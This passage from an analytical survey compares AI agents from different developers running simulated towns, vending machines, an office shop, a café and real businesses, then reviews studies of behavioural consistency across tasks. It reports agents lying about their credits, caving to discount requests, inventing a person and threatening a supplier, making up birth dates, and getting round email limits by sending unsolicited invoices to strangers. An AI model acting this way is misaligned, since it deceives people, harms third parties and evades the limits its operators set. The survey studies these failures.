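In the simulations described in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), Grok's town and Gemini's town each had about 46 crimes a day. Crimes made up a slightly larger share of actions by Gemini's agents (5.3%) than by Grok's (4.6%). Gemini's agents kept themselves alive, and their town lasted the full fifteen days. Grok's town, whose 183 crimes and early extinction are mentioned in the headline, lasted only about four. GPT-5-mini's agents broke almost no rules but neglected to do what they needed to survive, and all were dead within seven days.

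The Claude town had no crime and the most confirmed lies, at 18. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when it still had credits according to the records. The 18 exclude 11 deceptions that the agents had declared as experiments. A lie told to five neighbors counts as five, so all 29 cases amount to only about six episodes. The Claude town also ran for more days than Grok's, which gave its agents more time to lie. Even so, the Claude agents clearly did not follow all the rules, since deception was prohibited too.

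The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved nearly everything, although the prompt told every agent to weigh the pros and cons and "not simply vote 'for' everything". Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp. In the Village, agents from every developer similarly cheered one another's mistakes, but in the towns the other models disagreed with their neighbors much more often than Claude did.

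The crime figures are weaker evidence of failure than they appear, because the prompt partly invited conflict. Agents had a need for influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, but also classed physical violence as a crime. One role included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Whether a model commits crimes therefore depends on whether it treats the setup as a game with villains or gives priority to the prohibitions. So the towns probably measure how each model resolves contradictory instructions at least as much as how lawless it is.

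The town results are also weak evidence about developers. Emergence AI chose cheap models to limit the cost of the long runs, and used a version of Grok that does not reason before acting. Akkil and colleagues warn that the developers' flagship models may behave differently. They ran each town "several times", without saying how many, and found the same general outcome each time. This is better evidence than the radio stations provide, since each model ran only one station. But the published figures come from one run per town, so they don't show how much the crime counts varied between runs.

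Grok's agents mostly did not keep their habits when they shared a town with agents running other models. Crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. On the first day in the Grok town, a punch led to a counterpunch within a minute, and thefts and threats followed. A plausible explanation for the drop is that neighbors in the mixed town did not hit back, which would keep such conflicts from escalating, though the mixed town had only three Grok agents.

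Emergence AI puts more emphasis on the change in Claude, whose agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. But the logs contain only three violations in the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. After a Gemini agent, Flora, had twice burned down Kade's home and the town library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This shows that a model with a clean record can break rules under provocation, but it is weak evidence that Claude absorbs bad norms from its neighbors.

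Gemini agents committed most of the crime in the mixed town. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown by agent that Akkil and colleagues give. It is unclear why that breakdown totals 237 and not 352. Akkil and colleagues conclude that crime depends on the model rather than the role, and they point out that Kade's role produced far more violations when Grok filled it. But the third Gemini agent in the town, Anchor, committed only three crimes, even though its role called for manufacturing conflict. Flora and Mira each committed more than 100, so knowing the model was not enough to predict which of the three would commit many crimes.

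## Shops and other businesses run by different models

Failures are easier to count in a business than at a radio station, because a business keeps records of orders, payments and stock, while much of a station's work is a matter of taste. Profit alone is a poor guide, though, because an agent can make money by lying or lose it while acting honestly.

### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can keep doing an easy job for a long time. In the original version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks up wholesalers on the web and orders from them by email. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from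 the prices, the product range, the weekday, the season and the weather. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, so it has to rely on notes for anything older.

Andon ran each model five times and stopped every run after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the new version adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

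The benchmark became famous for the breakdowns of models from early 2025, which are now long out of date. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and eventually demanded that he pay $30,926.50 within one second. OpenAI's o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something to do, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

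Most of these breakdowns began with the same mistake, even though the models seem to behave in four or five distinct ways. A supplier's email gave the expected day of arrival, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, though the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The second agent then reported that there was nothing to stock. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. The timing of deliveries in the simulation therefore misled models from every developer, and the models differed only in how they reacted.

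The reactions also differed between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, the highest of any model, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In another poor run it blamed the machine's location, looked into permits for a new spot and arranged meetings with vendors. Someone who had watched only one of these runs might have misjudged how Sonnet usually behaves. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run and failed within days in the other four. After expressing despair, Gemini 2.0 Flash started to narrate its own situation as a story, noticed the date on an old delivery email, and went back to selling.

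Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents broke down because their memory had filled up. Across the models, the correlation between the day memory became full and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse than those that could see less. Forgetting therefore does not adequately explain these failures.

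Newer models earn far more than older ones and vary less between runs. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average balance of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182. For each of the top five models, the spread between runs was 7% to 19% of the average. The balances do not show how the models earned the money, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Claude models lied to suppliers and fixed prices with rivals far more often than other models did in the simulation.

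### Claude's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to talk with its customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees.

The employees soon talked the agent into handing out numerous discount codes. It let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is sycophancy, but counting only the demands that the agent refused at first would miss much of it,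 because the agent often gave in immediately. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests.

Some mistakes don't fit that explanation. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it priced them without looking up what they cost. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

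On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an Andon employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an invented meeting with that team, in which it had been told that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic does not know what caused this. The setup was misleading in small ways. For example, the agent had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

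Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model, and the agent got customer records, a web browser and a view of what it had paid for each item. New instructions also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more than a discount would. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared blind spots.

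The newer versions remained easy to persuade. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive. The agent accepted this and eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the new head of the business. Both agents also welcomed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until another employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

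Project Vend tested models from only one developer, so it can't show a difference between developers. GPT or Gemini might have given the same employees as many tungsten cubes. The project also can't show which change improved the shop, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

### A café that changed models

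In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona hires them, orders supplies and deals with permits. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first, and Andon then switched it to GPT-5.5 while the café stayed open. The switch meant that two developers' models managed the same premises, staff and menu, which is rare in these experiments.

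Gemini bought too much. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) put sales at more than $5,700 by May, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, gives that budget as $21,000 and lists purchases including 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the first weeks. Mona, the Gemini agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

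Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested to AP that the cause was Mona's limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text available to the model, the model could no longer take it into account. That could well explain the gloves and napkins, and the fault would then lie as much with the harness as with Gemini. It does not explain the eggs, where the problem was the missing stove, or the tomatoes, which Mona bought on purpose because fresh ones spoiled too fast.

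The opposite problem appeared under GPT-5.5. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, when most of the menu was unavailable and Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, had worked under both models. He remembered the earlier Mona as flexible and undemanding. The new one checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered buns.

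GPT-5.5 took over the business in a very different state, so its caution and Gemini's extravagance may not reflect a difference between the models. By the day of the visit, 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) remained of the 300,000 shown as the starting stake. A manager with so little money should buy less, whichever model it runs on. If Mona's notes survived the switch, GPT-5.5 could also read about Gemini's waste. Gemini had sometimes ordered too little as well. On some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

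Andon could separate these explanations by giving each model the same full budget and an empty storeroom, or by switching back to Gemini for a month. Until then, the evidence from the café is one barista's comparison and one reporter's visit. Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked door. Nextgov/FCW does not report which model was running the café at the time, so these mistakes can't be attributed to either one.

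The café remained unprofitable after the switch. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Fifteen real businesses

Andon's newest experiment fixes several of these weaknesses. In MMM-Bench, short for "Make Me a Million", three models each started five real businesses under the same rules (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a website, email and a way to take payments, and the model had to come up with the idea itself. Andon banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell to them) and required delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not simply get from a chatbot. All 15 businesses opened on 30 November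 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

All fifteen lost money. The sales and losses below come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18–$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95–$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130–$311 |

The ranges overlap, so the ranking by profit needs a statistical test before anyone relies on it. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by risking almost nothing. According to Andon, it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". It spent only $65 per business on advertising and would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. It asked for human help 21 times, although the experiment was supposed to run without any. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

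Four of the five businesses run by Claude Fable 5.2 made at least one sale, compared with one of the ten run by other models. Since each business started separately with its own idea, this is better evidence of a tendency than eleven sales by a single business would have been. The five businesses had $698 in revenue, mainly from permit reports for builders and printed programs for funerals, but spent more than that on advertising.

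Fable and Gemini 4 Neon also both faced a sign-up form that asked for a date of birth. Fable refused to enter one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon made up a date twice. It also promised customers things it did not yet have. But it finished tasks that the other two models passed to a human, so its willingness to fill in whatever a form required probably helped make it the most independent of the three.

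The invented birth dates fit the definition of confabulation, but they look more like a shortcut than a mistake about the facts. In Project Vend, by contrast, Claude seems to have lost track of what was real. Fable's refusal is weak evidence of honesty in general, since earlier Claude models often lied to simulated suppliers. A model could object to false personal details on a form and still bluff in a price negotiation.

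### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real businesses, imposed far fewer rules. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe, and telling them to make as much money as possible, starting immediately. After 72 hours the agents had sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers.

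Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid code reviews. When it hit the limit on outgoing email, it subscribed to a second email service, which soon blocked it too. It then got around the block by having Stripe email 50 invoices worth $12,350 to strangers who had ordered nothing. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and canceled the invoices.

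Grok 4.5 sold help with résumés. It took 373 email addresses from a public thread where people were looking for work, and one of those people complained of getting about three emails a day. Like Qwen, it hit an email limit and got around it with Stripe invoices, though only for $81 in total. Because two models from different developers responded to the same limit in the same way, the invoices are better evidence about the setup, with its blunt instruction and its limits on email, than about Qwen or Grok. Muse, a model from Meta, slept for more than 40 hours in a row, but this too is better evidence about the setup, because almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the experiment.

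GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model that Bottleneck Labs had tested before. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes that earlier trial, in which the model had 24 hours to promote an existing iPhone app with 61 users. Bot detectors and login errors kept it from using most ordinary advertising. It spent $99.50 on a campaign with 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app, in effect paying people to become customers. It also sent mass emails to people who had tested the app and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours. The app ended up free, with 66 users and no new revenue.

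In the later trial, GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages. It sent 20 sales messages, got no reply, and turned to publicizing its work and paying for exposure. In both trials, it began paying for attention after free methods failed. The heavy emailing seems more specific to the first trial, where the agent already had a list of users and only one day. But the trials also differed in their instructions and in the business, so the second was not a repeat of the first.

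### Conduct that recurs and conduct seen once

OpenAI's models have most often failed in these businesses by doing too little. The café ran short of food under GPT-5.5, and none of GPT-6 Astra's five businesses sold anything. In the simulated towns, GPT-5-mini's agents neglected to keep themselves alive. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed by doing too much, and Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, where an idle agent could not earn $15,000. If OpenAI's models do tend toward inaction, the tendency probably depends on the rules of the business or on whether the money is real.

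Claude models have repeatedly appealed to authorities when they were confused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI, Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened legal action, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 contacted Anthropic's security team. These cases come from two businesses, but all three models are old. Nothing similar appears in the accounts of Project Vend's second phase or of MMM-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini also looked for someone to complain to in its worst run, so the habit may not have been unique to Claude even then.

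Three versions of Claude gave in to customers, but all three ran the same shop and had much the same customers. None of the other businesses here had dozens of regulars who haggled for fun. The later Claude models may have lost this weakness, or they may not have had customers who would exploit it.

Google's older models expressed despair in the vending simulation, as Gemini 2.5 Pro later did in the AI Village. The reports on the café and on MMM-Bench describe a different tendency, to act before checking. Gemini ordered eggs without considering how to cook them, and Neon sold things it did not have. It is reasonable to hypothesize that Google's models tend to act before checking, but that description is loose enough to also cover Claude, which set prices for metal cubes without researching them.

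Grok has made false claims about money in two unrelated businesses. It announced nonexistent sponsors on the radio, and it billed people who had bought nothing in Bottleneck's trial. Qwen also billed people who had bought nothing, on a much larger scale, so only the invented sponsors were unique to Grok.

Other behavior has so far appeared in only one experiment. Claude's belief that it was a person in a blazer lasted less than two days and has no known cause. Neon's made-up birth dates and Fable's refusal to enter one are also single observations about each developer, but they would be easy to test again by giving several versions of each model a form that asks for a date of birth and repeating the test with different businesses.

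## Does a model fail the same way on different tasks?

Large collections of trajectories provide good evidence that a model keeps habits of working style, such as announcing a plan before every step, across different kinds of tasks. Specific errors, such as finishing a calculation and never saving the report, recur much less often, and many don't recur even when the same model tries the same task again.

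### Repeating an identical task

An error that a model makes only some of the time on one task is unlikely to appear reliably on other tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, five times on the same 32 coding test cases. The model failed 17 of the cases at least once, but only one of them in all five runs.

The pattern is much the same for single steps within a task. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), twelve models handled 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, three times each. In 30.6% of model-emergency pairs, the three runs included both successes and failures. For ten of the twelve models, more than half of the steps skipped in a failed run appeared in at least one of the model's other two runs of the same emergency, so a skipped step was usually a lapse.

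Small differences between runs can have larger effects in long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes three attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process a staff grievance in ordinary business software, with very different outcomes. Early choices, such as which application to open first, made the runs diverge. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs of a task. *SaaS-Bench* interprets this as a fixed way of failing, which may be right, but different mistakes can also produce the same score.

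Some models vary their actions much more than others when they repeat a task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Mehta then had the same models repair software, measured how much the number of steps varied, and found the same order from most to least consistent. The two orders would match by chance only once in 24 times, so how much a model varies may be one of its stable characteristics.

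A consistent model also repeats its mistakes. Claude took nearly the same route every time on 61% of the questions it mostly got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. An owner will therefore learn more about an agent's typical errors from a few runs of Claude than from a few runs of Llama. These shares are somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers for their wording. Mehta estimates that this explains about 30% of the consistent errors on the hardest questions.

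When a model repeats a task, its sequence of steps seems to change less than the details of each step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on 19 tasks, in 1,140 runs. The models tended to use the same tools in the same order but with different inputs. Consistency depended more on how clearly the task was worded than on which model did it.

Averages over many tasks are steadier still. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compared eight agents over three rounds of program optimization. The same agent's reward on the same task varied by about 7 to 13 points between runs, but only a few agents swapped places with their neighbors in the ranking. Small differences still take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, for a set of 500 coding tasks, researchers need about nine runs of the whole set to detect a difference of two percentage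 points in success rate, and about 36 to detect one point.

### Separating a model's habits from its task and harness

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest study of whether a model's habits carry over to different tasks. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks and sorted the tasks into 12 kinds, including programming, dialogue, web browsing, security and office work. They removed trajectories that were very short or of unclear origin and kept only models with data on at least two kinds of task. To stop common combinations from dominating, they drew at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and harness, balancing successes and failures where possible. This left 27,803 trajectories.

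The researchers measured two kinds of features. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. These labels produced 211 features of the agent's actions, such as how often a plan follows an evaluation. A word-counting program produced another 107 features of its language, such as the share of pronouns or polite words.

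An agent may plan a lot because the task demands it or because the harness asks for it. To remove these influences, Zhao and colleagues treat the value of a feature in one run as a sum:

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

Here μ is a baseline, the next three terms are the effects of the task, the harness and the model, and e is whatever remains. They estimate all the effects together and then subtract those of the task and the harness. Suppose that programming raises the share of planning steps by 10 percentage points and that one harness lowers it by 4. They would then adjust a programming run in that harness from 36% planning steps to 30%. (They also add the same constant to every run to keep the overall average unchanged.) They discard any harness that only one model used, because its effect couldn't be separated from the model's.

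The sum assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If one harness makes Claude plan more and GPT plan less, the formula has no term for that, and part of the effect may end up in the models' scores. Supporters of the setting view stress this kind of interaction between model and harness.

The adjusted features then had to pass three tests:

- **Stability on one kind of task.** For each model and kind of task, Zhao and colleagues split the runs at random into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. Each half has only half the data, so they corrected the correlation r to 2r / (1 + r) and required at least 0.7, which corresponds to an uncorrected correlation of about 0.54. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
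- **Consistency across kinds of task.** They correlated the models' averages on one kind of task with their averages on another and required a mean of at least 0.3 over all pairs of tasks. This left 118 features. A pair of tasks needed only four models in common, so some of the correlations behind the mean are very rough.
- **Differences between models.** They required an ICC of at least 0.10, which left 79 features.

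Of the language features, 48 of 107 (45%) passed, but only 31 of the 211 action features (15%) did. Models thus seem to keep their way of writing across tasks more than their way of acting. This matters because failures such as leaving a file unsaved or granting a discount are actions.

### Six working styles

Many of the 79 features rise and fall together. Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding such groups of features, to reduce the 79 to six factors. The first two factors in the table describe actions, and the other four describe language.

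| Factor | What a high score means | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B, MiniMax M2.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models, DeepSeek V2.5 | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
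| Responsible | Uses cooperative words such as "we" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checks with enthusiasm | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1, GLM-4.6, Claude 4.0 to 4.5 models | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B | Most models are near the average |

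The six factors measure less than their names imply, and none of them measures how often a model fails. A "responsible" model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, but it may still do careless work.

The closest evidence linking these factors to failure is that success on tasks correlates with planfulness (0.38) and with cooperative wording (−0.31). Newer models also plan more and use fewer cooperative words, so both correlations may partly reflect newer models being more capable. Zhao and colleagues also found almost no relation between the factors and models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. None of the four pairs that should match in meaning correlated significantly, and the largest correlation, 0.20, was in the wrong direction.

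The two action factors do not depend on any single kind of task. When Zhao and colleagues left out each of the 12 kinds one at a time and repeated the analysis, both factors came back almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor was much less robust and changed a lot when they left out software engineering. But the tasks are less varied than 12 separate kinds would be, because just over half of the sampled trajectories come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work whose tasks fall under several of the kinds. A habit that persists across command-line tasks might not persist in a different setting, such as a shop.

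The action labels are weaker evidence. A human labeled 56 steps to check the labeling model, and their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.22 for planning and slightly worse than chance for reflection. Reflection was also among the most consistent features across tasks, so the label may be a stable measure of something else. If the labeling model responds to wording, some of the differences it recorded in action may only be differences in wording. The agreement figures are imprecise, though, because they come from only 56 steps.

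If a feature just meets the ICC threshold of 0.10, 90% of its variation is between runs of the same model. Even for the most distinctive feature, the use of "we" (ICC 0.49), about half of the variation is between such runs. Averages over many runs are more reliable, as Epstein argued about people. With an ICC of 0.10, the average of 30 runs has a reliability of about 0.77.

### Recognizing a model by its style

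If a model keeps the same style across tasks, a program should be able to recognize that model on new tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) trained a program to tell coding agents apart and tested it on tasks missing from its training data. The program's accuracy hardly changed (by −0.007), so it must have learned more than how each agent handles particular tasks. The harness still matters a great deal, since some harnesses determine most of an agent's actions whichever model they run.

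*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) set a harder test, in which the program had to recognize 111 combinations of model and harness in unfamiliar code repositories. Guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. In a second test, it had to recognize 16 combinations across five programming languages, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Using a full behavioral profile, the program scored at least 85% on every measure.

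These scores alone do not separate the model's influence from the harness's. But the paper also compares models in the same type of harness, where GPT-5.5 made 69% of its edits by writing small Python scripts, compared with 4.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus used the built-in editing command for 37% of its edits, and GPT-5.5 for 0.5%. The two models clearly edit differently, but neither method is a failure.

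A model's behavior may also change from task to task in a characteristic way, which resembles Mischel's later idea that people respond consistently to each kind of situation. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) proposes a way to check which model a coding service really uses, based on 272 measurements of the agent's behavior on six test tasks. Sixty of these measurements record how much the behavior varies between tasks.

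*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) directly compared consistency on one task with consistency across tasks, using 9,191 runs of six older agents that repaired software. For each run, the study identified which aspects of the agent's behavior, such as its number of steps or errors, affected a statistical model's prediction of success. It then measured how similar these explanations were between runs, where 1 means identical. For the agent based on Llama 405B, the similarity was 0.35 between attempts at the same task and only 0.07 between different tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was about 0.8 for both.

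On this evidence, an agent can act the same way each time it attempts one task and still have no consistent approach across tasks. But the result depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared behavior instead of explanations, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the large gap between Claude and Llama disappeared. All the Llama agents ran in the same harness, so the gap may not come from the models. Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher across different tasks (0.77) than on repeated attempts at the same one (0.56).

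### Whether style belongs to the developer

Zhao and colleagues analyze models rather than developers, but their published scores for 78 models from eleven developers allow a rough comparison of developers. Differences between developers account for about 52% of the variation between models in planfulness. In deliberation the share is about 30%, and two thirds of that comes from three old Llama models. If developers made no difference, the share would still be about 13% by chance. A developer's models therefore resemble one another in planfulness, but about half the variation is between models from the same developer.

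OpenAI has the clearest family style. Fifteen of its 18 models score below average on planfulness. The exceptions are GPT-4o and the two newest models in the data, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this pattern may have ended. OpenAI's cooperative wording has lasted longer. Seventeen of the 18 models score above average on it, and GPT-5.5 is almost exactly average.

This may be partly because OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning of models such as o3 and GPT-5 private, so the trajectories probably include less of their planning and relatively more of the text they address to users. That can't be the whole explanation, because both patterns also fit GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, and the two GPT-OSS models, whose reasoning is public.

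Claude models have no such common style. The June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.97 on planfulness and the October 2024 release scores −0.96, measured in standard deviations across models. Claude Opus 4.5 scores −0.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.98, the highest of any model. Most of the Claude 4.0 to 4.5 models are among the most energetic, while Opus 4.8 is among the least.

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the published scores, once under a name with a date and once without, so comparing the two entries is a check on how far to trust such differences. On five of the six factors, the entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the absolutist factor they differ by three, at 2.38 and −0.66, which suggests that scores on this factor are not a reliable measure of a model. The reversals in planfulness are several times larger than the 0.66 gap between the two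 entries on that factor, so they are probably real.

Release dates complicate comparisons between developers. Newer models tend to score higher on planfulness (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and lower on deliberateness (−0.24), talkativeness (−0.36), cooperative wording (−0.68) and energy (−0.53). Some Chinese developers, such as Zhipu and Moonshot, have only fairly recent models in the data, and all of those models score above average on planfulness. The 52% therefore reflects differences in model age as well as differences between developers. OpenAI's models kept their cooperative wording while the industry as a whole was moving away from it, which makes that trait more notable.

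### The same error on a new task

Huang and colleagues used the sibling tasks described earlier to test whether specific errors carry over from one task to another. They built new test environments from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. A reference solution had to pass each new test, and an agent that did nothing had to fail it. A separate reviewer then looked for shortcuts and unfair requirements.

When an agent failed, a language model wrote an explanation with four parts: the mistake, the stage at which it happened, the condition that triggered it, and the correct action. Suppose an agent analyzes a table and stops without saving the CSV file that the task asked for. The proposed trigger is that the task requires a saved file. A sibling task might ask the agent to query a database and save the result as a JSON file. A judge then decides whether the agent made the same mistake on the sibling task.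 A wrong calculation or a failed attempt to save would not count as the same mistake.

Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage:

| Result on the sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 |
| It recurred on fewer than two thirds of the siblings | 26 |
| It recurred on at least two thirds ("agent behavior") | 20 |
| Too few siblings for a verdict | 25 |

Few errors recurred regularly, even though the scoring was fairly generous: one recurrence in several attempts at a sibling was enough.

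The 48 errors that never recurred are harder to interpret. The explanation may have been wrong, the error may have been specific to the original task, or it may have been a lapse that the agent would not have repeated even on the original task, as often happened in *AeroCopilotBench*. Rerunning the original task as often as the siblings would help separate these cases. For the 20 errors that did recur, only the agent that had failed took the sibling tests, and rival models might well make the same errors just as often.

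The language model GPT-5.6 Sol built and reviewed the tests, explained the failures and judged whether they recurred, and it was also one of the models under test. Despite the review, six of 20 randomly sampled test environments had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, so some recorded failures may be due to flawed tests.

Huang and colleagues also grouped all 1,244 failures they collected, from 22 combinations of model and harness, by cause. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure. Another 177 contain several failures, all from one combination, which makes them the best candidates for signatures. But agents attempted each task several times, so some of these groups may only contain the same error repeated on the same task.

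The other 27 groups include failures from more than one combination, often from different developers. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano and two GLM models kept planning a necessary action until the run ended, without ever taking it. Grok 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max kept researching and never wrote the required file.

How often failures recur depends on how finely we divide them. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule against loosely connected groups, 961 failures formed just 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. A very strict rule produced 665 groups, none of which included more than one combination. The setting they chose lies between these extremes and seems reasonable. Two human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to a sample of failures and correctly rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups.

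The choice of tasks also matters. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed one agent through 500 tasks from a single dataset, and 115 of its 142 failures closely resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent received a lesson after each failure. The tasks were much more alike than those Huang and colleagues used, and the measure compared the text of the error descriptions without testing what caused the errors. Errors probably recur readily on close variants of a task, which is useful to know for an owner whose agent does the same job every day.

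### Whether related agents share errors

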